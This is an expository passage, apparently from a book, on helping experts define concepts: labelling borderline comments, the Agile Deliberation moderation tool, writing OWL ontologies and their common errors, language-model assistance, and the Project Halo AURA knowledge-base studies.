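These findings suggest a procedure that needs only a spreadsheet. The woman with the political video channel could start by collecting comments she finds hard to judge, since she will learn little from the obvious ones. One participant in Shankar and colleagues' study thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. She could also ask a friend to label the same comments and keep the ones they label differently.

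Next she splits the concept into parts. She might decide that a harassing comment has to target a person and also has to threaten or demean that person. Then she sorts her borderline comments into kinds, decides each kind and writes down why:

| Kind of comment | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Insult aimed at a guest | Harassing | It demeans a particular person |
| Crude attack on a policy | Not harassing | It has no personal target |
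| Mock threat between two friends | Not harassing | The target knows it is a joke |
| Tenth polite request for a date | Harassing | The target has asked the sender to stop |

The last row does not fit her definition, because a polite request neither threatens nor demeans anyone. She has to change the decision or the definition. She would probably change the definition, adding a clause about contact that continues after someone has objected. Without the written reason, she might not notice the conflict. Written reasons also help with the problem in the EvalGen study. A reason such as "one common noun does no harm here" would justify relaxing the rule about proper nouns, but "the model always does this" would not.

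A few weeks after labeling a set of comments, the person who labeled them does it again without looking at her earlier labels. If most of the changes go in one direction, her concept has probably changed, and she needs to correct the old labels. If they go both ways, she may have been careless, or the definition may be too vague to decide those cases.

Professional content moderators already do much of this, according to *Agile Deliberation* (Wang, Stretcu and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 20 of their definitions and interviews with five of them. For the concept "beautiful images", moderators might include city parks and exclude factories, then come across an industrial site converted into a park. They found the first lists fairly easy to draw up but spent a long time looking for borderline cases like the converted site. Similarity search mostly returned pictures that looked alike but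 weren't borderline.

### Software that looks for hard cases

The program Agile Deliberation takes over this search. The user enters a concept, such as "healthy food", with a short description. A language model splits the concept into at most three parts and suggests kinds of image that might belong or not belong, such as fresh fruit or fried fast food, with pictures of each. The user decides which kinds to include, exclude or ignore.

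The program then looks for pictures that the resulting definition leaves in doubt. To find them, it has a language model write search queries such as "salads with heavy mayo dressings". It does not pick the pictures a classifier is least certain about, a common method in machine learning, because a classifier can be confident about a picture that people find doubtful. The program groups the search results so that each batch raises a single issue, perhaps the amount of creamy sauce. The user labels the pictures, compares her labels with the program's decisions and explains any disagreement in her own words.

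From these comments the language model drafts several new definitions. The program tests each of them as a prompt for an image classifier and keeps the one with the highest F1 on all the labels so far:

next definition = the candidate d with the largest F1(d, L),

where L is the set of pictures that the user has labelled in every round. She can then edit the text. This rule has a weakness when concepts evolve, because labels from a view that the user has abandoned count against the new definition until she corrects them.

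Wang, Stretcu and colleagues tested Agile Deliberation on nine people with no professional moderation experience. Each person had two 90-minute sessions, one using the program and one searching for borderline images and editing the definition by hand. The sessions used different concepts, because nobody can start afresh on a concept they have just settled. The concepts were "healthy food" and "paid to play", a kind of clickbait that promises unrealistic rewards for online entertainment. After working on the definition for about 45 minutes, participants labelled 200 new images as a test set. The table compares a classifier that used only the short description with one that used the finished definition.

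| Concept and method | F1, before and after | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid to play, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.80 → 0.63 |
| Paid to play, by hand | 0.43 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.42 | 0.84 → 0.68 |
| Healthy food, Agile Deliberation | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.99 → 0.84 |
| Healthy food, by hand | 0.82 → 0.79 | 0.73 → 0.80 | 0.92 → 0.79 |

The work made the definitions narrower. Precision rose in every group and recall fell, which would not suit a channel owner who mainly wants to catch abuse.

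Before the two "healthy food" groups had done any work, the classifier's precision was 0.33 for one and 0.73 for the other, although recall was above 0.9 for both. If it flagged roughly the same images each time, the second group must have counted about twice as many of them as healthy. That group already had a classifier close to its own concept, so it had little to gain, and its result is weak evidence about working by hand. The "paid to play" comparison is fairer, but there the program was ahead by only 11 points to 8, with a handful of people in each group.

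The evidence that the program made the work easier is stronger. Participants reported less effort (3.11 against 4.67) and less stress (1.67 against 3.00), and all nine preferred it. But they rated the two methods almost the same for ease of creating a comprehensive definition, and they all came from Google, where most of the researchers worked.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from a better definition rather than from wording that suited Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model behind the classifier. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues gave the finished definitions to two smaller Qwen models. For "paid to play", the definitions written by hand now brought larger gains (15 and 12 points) than those from Agile Deliberation (6 and 10). For "healthy food", the definitions from Agile Deliberation still brought larger gains.

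### How well a perfect classifier would score

The classifier's F1 of 0.59 is low, but participants labelled the test images only once, and some of those labels were probably slips. One set of labels isn't enough to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the classifier. Having the same person label the images again makes an estimate possible.

Suppose the channel owner labels 1,000 comments twice and gives the same label to 900 of them. Let e be the share of comments on which a single pass departs from her settled judgement, the answer she would give after thinking the case through. With only two possible labels, the passes agree when both are right or both are wrong. If slips are independent and equally common in the two passes,

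(1 − e)² + e² = 0.9,

e = (1 − √(2 × 0.9 − 1)) / 2 ≈ 0.053.

Each pass therefore contains about 53 slips. She mislabels about three comments in both passes. The other 50 slips in each pass produce the 100 disagreements. A classifier that matched her settled judgement on every comment would score only about 95% against either pass. If her real classifier scores 94%, more training may do little except teach it her slips. For the experts who agreed with themselves 81.7% of the time, the same formula gives a ceiling of about 90%.

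The formula can mislead, because slips often aren't independent. If the owner's concept evolved and the second pass reflects her settled view, all 100 disagreements are errors in the first pass. A perfect classifier would then score 90% against the first pass and 100% against the second. The symmetry test on the nine experts suggests that this happens to some extent. If she instead misreads sarcasm the same way both times, the passes agree on those errors and the true ceiling is below 95%. A classifier trained on her labels could score above that ceiling by learning to misread sarcasm as she does.

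The effect on F1 can be much larger when the concept is rare. If only 50 of the 1,000 comments are harassing and she mislabels 5% of each kind, she will mark about 47 harassing comments correctly, but she will also mark about 47 harmless ones as harassing. A perfect classifier measured against her labels would then have a precision of 95%, a recall of 50% and an F1 of about 0.66. Real labeling mistakes tend to fall near the concept's boundary, so she should mislabel fewer of the plainly harmless comments than this example assumes.

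She can remove most of the errors without labelling everything a third time. If she rechecks the 100 comments she labelled differently in her two passes, and settles each one correctly, the only errors left will be the three comments she mislabelled both times.

### One shared definition or several personal ones

In 1893 the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables, not fruit, for tax purposes, reasoning that the law should follow the ordinary meaning of words, as Marti and colleagues recount. But Noba describes a 1979 experiment by James Hampton in which participants narrowly judged that tomatoes were not vegetables. Importers still needed a single answer before their goods arrived.

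Flood plains also need a shared definition. Two developers with neighbouring fields should face the same rule, and someone buying a house relies on a definition that she had no part in writing. A shared definition also gives people a text to cite when they appeal against a decision, and it lets several labellers pool their work. The later discussion of objectives covers public processes for writing shared principles of this kind.

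But a compromise may suit nobody. The two "healthy food" groups had such different standards that a definition halfway between them would have been too strict for one and too lenient for the other. There is little reason to compromise when a decision mainly affects the person who makes it, as with a viewer's own comment filter. The finding that moderation works better with information about the individual user also favours personal definitions.

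Personal definitions take work, though, and in the Agile Deliberation study 45 minutes of that work produced an F1 of just under 0.6. They also don't protect third parties. If a viewer hides a threat against another person, everyone else can still read it.

A group can agree on the wording of a concept without agreeing on what it covers. In the EvalGen study, all the participants wanted outputs without hashtags. One meant that the model should not extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. Both got the same automatic check for the hash character, which suited only the second person.

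As a reasonable compromise, the video channel's owner could define real threats, mock threats, personal insults and reclaimed slurs once for everybody, hide real threats from all viewers, and let each viewer decide about the rest. That would take each viewer a few choices instead of 45 minutes. It only works if viewers understand the categories in the same way, and Marti and colleagues' results suggest that viewers will assume they do. The owner should therefore test this before relying on the list, by having several viewers separately label a few dozen borderline comments for each category.

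## Writing concepts in ontology editors

Once the hydrologist has decided what she means by "flood plain", she can try to write the definition as a rule for a program to apply. She would probably use Protégé, a free ontology editor from Stanford University. It saves her work in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a standard formal language that many reasoning programs accept. She can use her knowledge of rivers to decide what to write, but she will also need to learn how the program interprets each statement.

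### From a list of words to a working ontology

Ontology builders usually start by writing competency questions, which are questions the finished ontology should be able to answer, such as "Which building plots are on a flood plain?" They then model the concepts in OWL, and finally check that the model has no logical faults and answers the questions (Saeedizade, 2025).

Her question needs at least four classes: river, land area, flood plain and building plot. She arranges them in a hierarchy, in which every instance of a lower class is also an instance of the class above it. "Flood plain" goes under "land area" because every flood plain is an area of land. "River bank" does not go under "river" because a bank is part of a river, not a kind of river.

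Next she adds relations, such as "borders", which can link a field to a river. Then come the axioms. In the notation that Protégé uses, her definition looks roughly like this:

FloodPlain EquivalentTo LandArea and (borders some River) and (yearlyFloodChance some decimal[>= 0.01])

"EquivalentTo" makes the statement work in both directions, so the program will classify any land that meets the conditions as a flood plain. If she chose "SubClassOf", the program could infer that a known flood plain meets the conditions, but it would never identify a new one. She also has to simplify the earlier rule, in which the chance of flooding depended on both the site and the river. An OWL relation links only two things, so here each site has a single flood chance, whichever river the water comes from.

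Finally she runs a reasoner, the program that draws conclusions from the axioms. This can save a lot of work. In several biological ontologies, reasoners supply subclass links for about half of the terms, according to *Dynamic Retrieval Augmented Generation of Ontologies using Artificial Intelligence (DRAGON-AI)* (Toro, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, 2024).

The reasoner also reports contradictions. If she has stated that no land area is a waterway and then puts "ditch" under both classes, it reports that nothing can be a ditch, and Protégé can list the axioms responsible. But if she types "canal" where she meant "river", the ontology will still be consistent, so the reasoner won't report the mistake.

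Even people who work with ontologies don't find the software easy to use. *Initial Evaluation of the Usability of Front-End Ontology Tooling* (Kronk and Jain, 2026) surveyed ontology researchers in October 2025 with a standard questionnaire that scores usability from 0 to 100. Protégé averaged 61 among its 26 users. The 16 who knew it well gave it 67 on average and the six who knew it less well gave it 48, although with so few people the gap could be chance (p = 0.098). The survey went only to researchers in the field, so someone outside it, such as a hydrologist, could well rate the software lower on first use.

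### Writing rules in restricted English

She can avoid the notation by using a controlled natural language, a restricted form of English that a program can translate into logic without ambiguity. Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, developed one called Rabbit for its own subject specialists. In Rabbit, she would type "Every flood plain borders a river" and the software would translate it into OWL.

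*Involving Domain Experts in Authoring OWL Ontologies* (Dimitrova, Denaux and colleagues, 2008) tested how well people who know a subject can describe its concepts in a controlled language. The study recruited 16 students at the University of Leeds, half from geography and half from earth and environment. The students had studied hydrology, flooding or water pollution, but none had heard of OWL. Eight used ROO, the researchers' own editor for the controlled language Rabbit, and eight used ACEView, an editor for a different controlled language. Each two-hour session included ten minutes of training and an hour of writing, during which the student tried to describe eight or nine concepts such as "river", "ditch" and "reservoir".

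Both tools translated sentences into OWL and flagged those they could not translate. At first, most students thought these messages meant they had got a fact about rivers wrong, when the problem was their grammar. ROO also guided users through the whole job, prompting them to describe each concept in ordinary language before defining it formally, and suggesting a next step when they clicked on a "guide dog".

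An expert at Ordnance Survey wrote a benchmark ontology for each subject, and the researchers scored the students' work against it:

score = matching axioms + other valid axioms − missing axioms − errors

| | ROO | ACEView |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per axiom | 0.13 | 0.4 |
| Mean score against the benchmark | 2.5 | −4.25 |
| Mean gain in knowledge of modelling (−6 to 12) | 5 | 0.38 |
| "The tool was frustrating" (median, 1 to 7) | 3 | 5 |

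The ROO users made about a third as many errors per axiom as the ACEView users, but the ACEView users wrote more axioms. On average, an ACEView user produced 1.5 more exact matches, three more valid axioms of other kinds and eight more errors than a ROO user. Dimitrova and colleagues think the ACEView ontologies would take longer to repair, which is plausible because someone would have to find the errors first.

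The scoring favoured ROO in one respect, because students lost no points for concepts they never reached. None of the ROO users finished the list, while two of the ACEView users did. Ordnance Survey also funded the project and supplied the expert who set the benchmark.

With eight people per tool, one weak or strong student could shift the averages a lot. Dimitrova and colleagues call the difference in the combined score significant at the 95% level, but their table gives p ≤ 0.1. This is probably a misprint for 0.01, because with eight people in each group, their test statistic (U = 9) corresponds to a p-value of about 0.007 on a one-sided test, or 0.015 on a two-sided one.

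None of the 16 ontologies was usable without changes, but almost a quarter of the students wrote axioms that matched roughly half of the benchmark after only ten minutes of training. Dimitrova and colleagues concluded that subject experts could write most of an ontology and leave the difficult parts to an engineer. An hour is too short to test this conclusion properly, and some projects have had subject experts enter knowledge for months.

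### How "flood plain" became a single object

One of the environment students typed "Flood-plain borders a river" in ACEView. The sentence is reasonable English, but because it lacks the word "every", the program treated "Flood-plain" as a name, like "Scotland", and created an instance instead of a class. The student's next correct sentence, "Flood-plain is a sediment-deposition", added the fact that this one object is a deposit of sediment.

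The sentence with "every" and the sentence without it translate into different logic:

With "every": ∀x [FloodPlain(x) → ∃r (River(r) ∧ Borders(x, r))]

Without "every": ∃r [River(r) ∧ Borders(floodplain, r)]

Suppose the student later records that Mill Meadow, the riverside field from the earlier example, is a flood plain. The reasoner can conclude from the first statement that Mill Meadow borders a river. It can conclude nothing about Mill Meadow from the second statement, because that statement is about a different object. There is no contradiction, so no error message appears. The student would find the mistake only by spotting "Flood-plain" among the instances, or by asking about a real field and getting no answer.

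ROO did not prevent this error. One user entered "Flood Plain is a Land Area" where Rabbit requires "is a kind of", and also created an instance instead of a subclass. Dimitrova and colleagues point out that software could easily detect a missing "every" and prompt the user about it.

### Other common errors

Students also gave classes too many parents. In one ACEView ontology, "drainage" sat directly under five classes, including "depression", "long trench" and "narrow trench". A class can properly have two parents, but it inherits every axiom about each of them, so a later statement about depressions would apply to drainage whether or not the author intended it. A single parent, "trench", with length and width as properties, would be easier to maintain. The researchers counted an error for every extra parent, so "drainage" contributed four. Extra parents were much more common with ACEView,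 which explains some of the difference in error rates.

Another frequent mistake concerns "some" and "only". Compare two conditions on a site x:

borders some River: ∃r [Borders(x, r) ∧ River(r)]

borders only River: ∀r [Borders(x, r) → River(r)]

If Mill Meadow borders a river and a road, it meets the first condition and fails the second, because a road is not a river. A plot that borders nothing fails the first condition and meets the second. In ordinary English, "it borders only rivers" implies that it borders at least one river, but "only" in OWL does not imply this.

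OWL treats a missing fact as unknown, but newcomers also tend to assume that whatever they leave out is false. If the record for Canal Yard listed the canal without ruling out a river, the program could no longer infer that the site is not a flood plain. Similarly, OWL allows something to be both a river and a canal until someone adds an axiom that rules this out. Authors rarely think to add it because the distinction is obvious to people.

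*How Easy is it to Learn a Controlled Natural Language* (Williams, Power and Third, 2014) repeats a list of beginners' errors that Alan Rector and colleagues compiled in 2004 from their experience of teaching OWL. The list includes the misuse of "only", the assumption about missing facts, and confusion over "and", "or" and "not". For example, a planner who wants a rule to cover rivers and canals may type "River and Canal", but in OWL that means the class of things that are both a river and a canal, which is probably empty.

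Williams and colleagues then studied how such errors arise. They gave two OWL experts and four novices three short video lessons on a controlled language called OWL Simplified English, each followed by a ten-minute exercise. Participants had to turn a passage about acids from Simple Wikipedia into an ontology. Earlier experiments had mostly supplied knowledge that the experimenters tidied beforehand, but OWL could not express some of this passage. For instance, the passage says that people can "commonly" identify acids by their sour taste. OWL has no equivalent of "commonly", and most participants wrote in effect that all acids taste sour.

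The experts wrote 26 sentences on average. Three of the novices wrote about 15 each, and the fourth wrote three. Everyone quickly learned to write sentences such as "An acid is a substance". But three of the four novices entered "acid" as both a class and an instance, even though the editor showed classes and instances in different colours. One novice wrote "Tartaric acid is used only in baking", although the passage mentions baking as one use.

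Novices also left out facts that seemed too obvious to state, such as that a strong acid is an acid. A program cannot infer this from the name "strong acid", which it treats as an arbitrary label like "C417".

The editor's message pane also showed the OWL statement it was building from each sentence. Anyone who understood the statement could have noticed when a class had turned into an instance. Eye-tracking worked for five of the six participants, and none of the five spent more than 1% of their viewing time on that pane in the first exercise. Williams and colleagues suggest moving the pane to a better position. That might help, but novices who looked at it would still have to understand OWL, which the controlled language was supposed to make unnecessary.

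### Forms and guided questions

A tool can prevent many of these errors by giving people fewer ways to write a statement. *Which methods are the most effective in enabling novice users to participate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) compared four ways of adding a term to an ontology of sedges, a family of grass-like plants. Quick Form was a single web page with a few boxes. Wizard took users through a series of questions, such as whether the new term was part of something else. The other two were existing tools. WebProtégé is a simplified online version of Protégé, and Wikidata is the public database that supplies structured facts to Wikipedia.

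The 33 participants were graduate students in information science, and over 90% had never edited anything in Protégé. They each watched demonstration videos and then used all four tools, in varying order, to enter the same information about the term "leaf blade". The researchers divided the job into nine subtasks, including adding a definition, a synonym and the fact that a leaf blade is part of a leaf.

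| Method | Subtasks completed | Mean time (minutes) | Confidence afterwards (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick Form | 35% | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Wizard | 71% | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| WebProtégé | 53% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Wikidata | 42% | 6.8 | 2.3 |

The times exclude outliers and participants who did not report finishing. With Wizard, 27% of the students completed all nine subtasks correctly, while nobody did so with any other tool.

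Quick Form scored low largely because it had no boxes for five of the nine subtasks. On the other four, the students succeeded about 79% of the time. Yet all 33 reported completing the task with Quick Form, and they felt more confident with it than with any other tool. They had filled every box and had no sign that anything was missing. A hydrologist using such a form would likewise have no sign that embankments were missing if its designer had not thought to ask about them.

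Three professional botanists also tried the tools together and talked through what they were doing. They worried that Wizard's detailed questions would prompt people to add incorrect relations. One said the list of terms in WebProtégé "put me right at home", and they thought they could learn the tool quickly if their role required it. They gave up on Wikidata partway through. It seems that people who know the subject well may want to see the whole hierarchy, which a form hides.

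The experiment gave the students all the facts about leaf blades, so it tested whether they could put those facts in the right places. Someone describing her own concept also has to decide what the facts are, so Wizard's 71% is a poor guide to how well she would do.

### Language models that interview the expert

Since 2024, researchers have used language models to help with that earlier decision. OntoChat, a 2024 chatbot, asks people who will use the ontology, what those users want to achieve, how they work now and what data they have. It turns the answers into a "user story", a short account of one imaginary user, and extracts competency questions from the story. *Bench4KE* (2025) reports that a test recreating the design of an existing music ontology supported the approach.

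*Improving Ontology Requirements Engineering with OntoChat and Participatory Prompting* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that early users struggled to get good stories out of the OntoChat chatbot. In sessions with ten people, a researcher rewrote each request as a more detailed prompt for GPT-4o. One participant, a software engineer, wanted a story about museum exhibits that visitors can touch. The first answers were too general, and they improved only after the engineer asked for details such as sensor data and compatible devices. The researchers turned the successful prompts into templates for later users. Many of the participants already knew about language models and structured knowledge, so a hydrologist working alone might have needed even more help. Current models probably need less careful prompting than GPT-4o did.

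*IDEA2* (Watkiss-Leek, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that does most of the writing for the expert. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts competency questions from existing documents. Subject experts accept or reject each question on a shared web page, with comments, and the model rewrites the rejected ones. For example, the experts rejected "What result blueprints are defined for a technique?" and accepted a version that asked for the names of the result definitions.

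Four specialists at Unilever reviewed 103 questions about a data standard for laboratory results. They accepted 98 in the first round, which took them 23 minutes on average, and four more after revision. This is fast, but the experiment could not measure whether they accepted questions they should have rejected, because nobody had planted faulty questions or independently marked the bad ones.

The agreement between the four is less reassuring than it looks. Any two of them gave the same verdict 89.8% of the time. But 93.4% of all verdicts were acceptances, and two people who accepted questions at random at that rate would agree on

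0.934² + 0.066² ≈ 87.7%

of them. Agreement was therefore barely better than chance, and the specialists had little in common in what they rejected. Either the few rejections were mostly matters of taste, or some of the specialists were missing problems that others saw.

*Elenchus* (Allen, 2026) instead uses the model to challenge the expert. The expert asserts some claims and denies others, and the model looks for combinations that conflict. Suppose the hydrologist asserts that every flood plain borders a river and that Saltmarsh Field is a flood plain, but denies that the field borders a river. The model points out the conflict, and she can withdraw one of these three positions, refine it (perhaps flood plains can also border the sea), or reply that there is no conflict.

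If she accepts the conflict, the program stores it as an inference, which means that anyone who asserts the first two claims may not deny the third. It stores only what she has accepted. She could later add an exception for land behind embankments without rewriting the definition, because Allen uses a logic in which extra information can cancel an inference. In classical logic, she would have to rewrite it.

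This design limits the harm from false objections because the expert can dismiss them quickly, but it does not protect her against conflicts that the model misses. Allen tried the method on an existing ontology for recording where data comes from, and a single session revealed tensions that matched documented decisions by its designers. He has not yet shown that the method works for people who don't already know the designers' reasons.

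### Who notices the errors in a draft

A language model can also write the ontology itself. In *Ontology Generation using Large Language Models* (2025), models using the better prompting methods covered noticeably more of the required competency questions than students on a semantic-web course had. In a talk about this work, Lippolis (2025) listed faults that experts had found in the drafts, including duplicate classes, missing or badly defined axioms and poor hierarchies.

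Some of the faults are hard to see without training. An OWL author can state a relation's domain, the kind of thing the relation starts from. If one axiom in a draft gives "floods" the domain "river" and another gives it the domain "sea", OWL combines them, so the program infers that anything that floods a field is both a river and a sea. Most readers will assume the axioms mean that rivers and seas can both flood things. *Ontology Learning with LLMs* (2025) found that domains were among the harder axioms for models to identify, though the best model in its benchmark, o1, is now old.

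Drafts from newer models also differ greatly. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (2026) had three such models write ontologies for UniProt, a database of proteins, and used the ontologies to check database queries. Claude Opus 5.5's ontologies caught 60% of the artificial faults that changed a query's answer, and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct queries. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's caught 84% but wrongly flagged 60%, and Qwen3.8-27B's results were similar to DeepSeek's.

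Suppose 100 of 1,000 queries are faulty. The Opus ontologies would catch about 60 of them and raise about 93 false alarms. The DeepSeek ontologies would catch 84 and raise about 536 false alarms, so roughly six out of seven of their alarms would be false. A user who tested the ontologies only on queries known to be faulty would prefer DeepSeek's, because her test would not reveal the false alarms.

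Toro and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether people notice errors. They asked ontology editors and curators to rate definitions of biological and environmental terms from 1 to 5, without revealing which ones a person had written. Human definitions averaged 4.07 overall, and GPT-4's averaged 3.57. The raters also stated their confidence in each judgement. The more confident they were, the lower they rated the models' definitions relative to the human ones, and the least confident raters saw no difference. Several commented that they felt the AI was "gaslighting" them. The models date from 2023, and newer ones would presumably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes might be subtler.

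A model's help can also make people less accurate. In *Large Language Models Assisting Ontology Evaluation* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2025), 19 ontology engineers each completed 20 tasks, deciding in each whether an ontology could answer a competency question. For half of the tasks, they saw a suggested answer from the model o1-preview. Correct suggestions improved their accuracy, but wrong ones reduced it below their unaided level. The suggestions also made the tasks feel easier. The participants the study calls non-experts were ontology engineers who were not professors.

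None of these studies gave faulty drafts to people without training in ontologies, so it is still unknown how many errors a hydrologist, for example, would catch. The results suggest that this depends on the kind of error. If a draft describes flood plains as land above the reach of floods, she will notice at once. Her confidence in the subject should also help her with subtler factual mistakes, but it won't help her see that "only" should have been "some", or that a class has become an instance. Even ontology engineers, who knew what to look for, missed some errors when a model's output indicated that there were none.

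She may do better to leave the OWL alone and test the draft on sites she knows, such as Mill Meadow and Canal Yard. If she asks whether Mill Meadow borders a river and the program can't answer, something is wrong, even if she can't tell which axiom is at fault. The questions need careful wording too. *When CQs Go Wrong* (Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up analysis of the same 19 engineers, found that the question "Which resources mention an organ builder?" misled some of them. "Resources" meant documents, but in several European languages the similar word can also mean money, and some participants searched the ontology for finance.

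## Building a large knowledge base with subject experts

The students in the editor studies had an hour or two to write a handful of concepts. A knowledge base, the store of facts and rules that a reasoning program uses, may need thousands of concepts, and the people writing them have months to improve. Project Halo measured how well subject experts do over that longer period.

Vulcan, a company started by Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen, wanted a "Digital Aristotle" that could answer new questions about science and explain its answers. In a six-month pilot that began in 2002, three teams of AI specialists encoded part of the chemistry syllabus for the Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American school students take for university credit. Their programs answered 30 to 50% of the exam questions correctly. But specialists had entered all the knowledge and translated every question into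 logic, which was impractical on a large scale. So from 2004 Vulcan paid for tools that physicists, chemists and biologists could use themselves. SRI International, the University of Texas at Austin and Boeing developed the best of these, AURA. *Project Halo Update* (Gunning, Chaudhri and colleagues, 2010) describes how AURA worked and how well its users did.

### How AURA hid the logic

An AURA author drew a concept map, a diagram of boxes joined by labelled arrows. To describe a eukaryotic cell, she would put the cell in the main box, draw "has part" arrows to a ribosome, a nucleus and a chromosome, and add an "is inside" arrow from the chromosome to the nucleus. The program read the drawing as a rule:

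∀x [EukaryoticCell(x) → ∃r ∃n ∃c (Ribosome(r) ∧ Nucleus(n) ∧ Chromosome(c) ∧ HasPart(x, r) ∧ HasPart(x, n) ∧ HasPart(x, c) ∧ IsInside(c, n))]

The main box always stood for every instance of the class, so an author couldn't make the mistake of the student who left out "every" and turned flood plains into a single object. This rule runs only from the cell to its parts. If the author wanted AURA to recognise a eukaryotic cell by its nucleus, she marked that part of the map as sufficient, which does the job of "EquivalentTo" in Protégé. Maps could also link two parts of the same cell, as the arrow between the chromosome and the nucleus does. OWL cannot fully capture such structures, according to *Comparative analysis of knowledge representation and reasoning requirements* (Chaudhri, Elenius and colleagues, 2014).

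AURA also filled in details that users left out. If someone drew two boxes for water and said they were the same, the program also merged their hydrogen and hydroxide ions, although this did not follow logically. Gunning and colleagues acknowledge that such guesses can be wrong, but say that this was rare and that the guesses made the maps much easier to edit.

Authors started with a library of general classes, such as "attach", "move" and "physical object", built by knowledge engineers, who are trained to put knowledge into formal languages. AURA also contained an electronic copy of the textbook. When an author highlighted a paragraph and underlined the important words, the program suggested existing classes that might match them.

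A subject expert using AURA could create new classes but not new relations. When she joined two boxes, AURA listed the relations that could hold between them. If none was suitable, she had to ask a knowledge engineer for another. Some relations came with a grammatical clue. For example, "raw material" covered anything that a process consumes, and experts could recognise it as the object of a verb such as "use".

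A fixed list of relations keeps biologists from inventing different names for the same relation, but some sentences can't be translated well using only that list. The engineers kept it short so that biologists would need little training. *KB Bio 101* (Chaudhri, Elenius and colleagues, 2014) gives "Energy exists in various forms" as an example of a sentence that was hard to encode, because it doesn't name any of the forms. Sentences about what researchers suspected or concluded were also hard to encode.

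### Nine new authors and three experienced ones

BBN Technologies, an outside contractor, ran the main evaluation in 2008 and 2009. There were nine newly trained authors, three each in physics, chemistry and biology. Most were graduate students or graduates, and none had studied AI. They took a 20-hour course and then spent about 120 hours over four weeks entering knowledge from selected textbook pages (44 in biology, 67 in chemistry and 78 in physics). One experienced author in each subject also encoded the same material. These three had graduate degrees and had worked with AURA's developers for many months.

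Authors could practise on a set of reference questions while they worked. AP teachers wrote new questions for the test, and neither the authors nor the developers saw them until the experienced authors had finished. To compare authors, BBN and SRI chose 50 of the new questions in each subject, all suited to the kinds of reasoning AURA could do. Two other AP teachers graded the answers.

AURA could not process the questions as written, so undergraduates and recent graduates with four hours' training rewrote them in a controlled language. One question described a cell with a wall, a nucleus and a large central vacuole, seen through an electron microscope, and asked which of four kinds of cell it probably was. The questioner had to leave out the microscope and turn each option into a yes-or-no question. She also knew the right answer, so she could tell when a wording had worked. Gunning and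 colleagues therefore regard the scores as an upper limit on what ordinary users would score.

The choice of questions greatly affected the scores. The experienced biologist's knowledge base answered 76% of the 50 selected questions correctly, but only 47% of all the new ones. Gunning and colleagues point out that newly trained authors scored in the 40–50% range, as the AI specialists had in the pilot. That comparison overstates the new authors' performance, because their questions had been picked to suit the program.

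In physics, the experienced author did better than the newly trained ones, partly because AURA made it hard to describe forces. In chemistry, the two groups did about equally well, but the experienced chemist's knowledge base answered only 18% of all the new questions and 44% of the selected ones. Gunning and colleagues attribute the similar results to a floor effect, meaning that the experienced author scored so low that the newly trained ones had little room to do worse. The chemistry results therefore don't show whether experience with AURA matters.

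### The effect of more time

In biology, the experienced author had done clearly better than the newcomers, but had also spent about 600 hours on the knowledge base, five times as long as they had. Gunning and colleagues then gave one newly trained biologist another 180 hours and asked an experienced author to build the same knowledge base in 120 hours.

| Author | Hours of entry | Correct on the 50 selected questions |
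|---|---|---|
| Newly trained | 120 | 21% |
| Newly trained, same person | 300 | 60% |
| Experienced | 120 | 60% |
| Experienced | about 600 | 76% |

The newcomer gained 39 points in 180 hours, or one point every four to five hours. She said the extra time had given her a much better understanding of AURA and of her own knowledge base. Judging by the scores, the experienced author gained about one point every 30 hours between 120 and 600 hours, so the returns seem to diminish.

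With one person on each side, it matters which of these differences could be chance. If each answer is simply right or wrong, a score of 60% on 50 questions has a standard error of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 50) ≈ 0.07,

or seven percentage points. The newcomer's rise from 21% to 60% is much too large to come from a lucky choice of questions. The gap between 60% and 76% is less secure, and the two scores of 60% could easily hide a real difference of ten points.

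This calculation accounts for chance in which questions were asked, but not for differences between people. Gunning and colleagues gave the extra time to one of their better newcomers, and a weaker one might have levelled off at 40%. The experienced author had probably encoded these pages before, since the main evaluation had only one experienced author per subject. Some of that author's advantage at 120 hours may therefore have come from knowing the chapters rather than the tool.

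How people worded the questions could also affect the scores. In the main biology test, the newcomers' knowledge bases scored about 20 points higher when inexperienced questioners used them, because some of the questioners took shortcuts that left the program less reasoning to do. If the wording was more lenient at 300 hours than at 120, that could explain some of the rise in scores, though probably not all of it.

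The follow-up shows that a biologist with no AI background can build a fairly competent knowledge base in 300 hours. It also shows that a test at 120 hours can badly underestimate a person's ability, which is a reason to be careful with studies that test people only once. It doesn't show how many other biologists would do as well.

### Three biologists working together

SRI then tried having a team encode the syllabus together. Two knowledge engineers from an organisation in India learned to teach the AURA course, then trained three biologists at home. "Contributors" each encoded portions of the syllabus, and an "integrator" combined their work. AURA had no software for sharing a knowledge base, so the team coordinated the work outside the program. The team spent about as much time in total as the three newly trained biologists in the main evaluation had spent working separately, which would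 be roughly 360 hours.

Their knowledge base answered 75% of all the new questions correctly, compared with 47% for the experienced author working alone. This is the project's most encouraging result because it covers the full set of questions rather than the selected 50. Gunning and colleagues give a qualified "yes" on whether the team outperformed their own expert.

It is less clear that teamwork was the reason. The three biologists had knowledge engineers available to help, and AURA's developers supported those engineers constantly at first. The test questions were new to the biologists, but SRI had already used them in the main evaluation, so the people who designed the training and gave the advice knew what the earlier knowledge bases had got wrong. A fairer test would have used questions SRI had not already used and given a single author the same help.

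### Planning such a project

A hydrologist encoding a manual on flooding should expect to spend hundreds of hours on it. The newcomer in the follow-up spent almost seven hours per textbook page to reach 60% on favourable questions. A manager who judged the hydrologist's work a few weeks after the course might give up just before it became useful, so it would be better to test her every month or so and stop when the scores level off.

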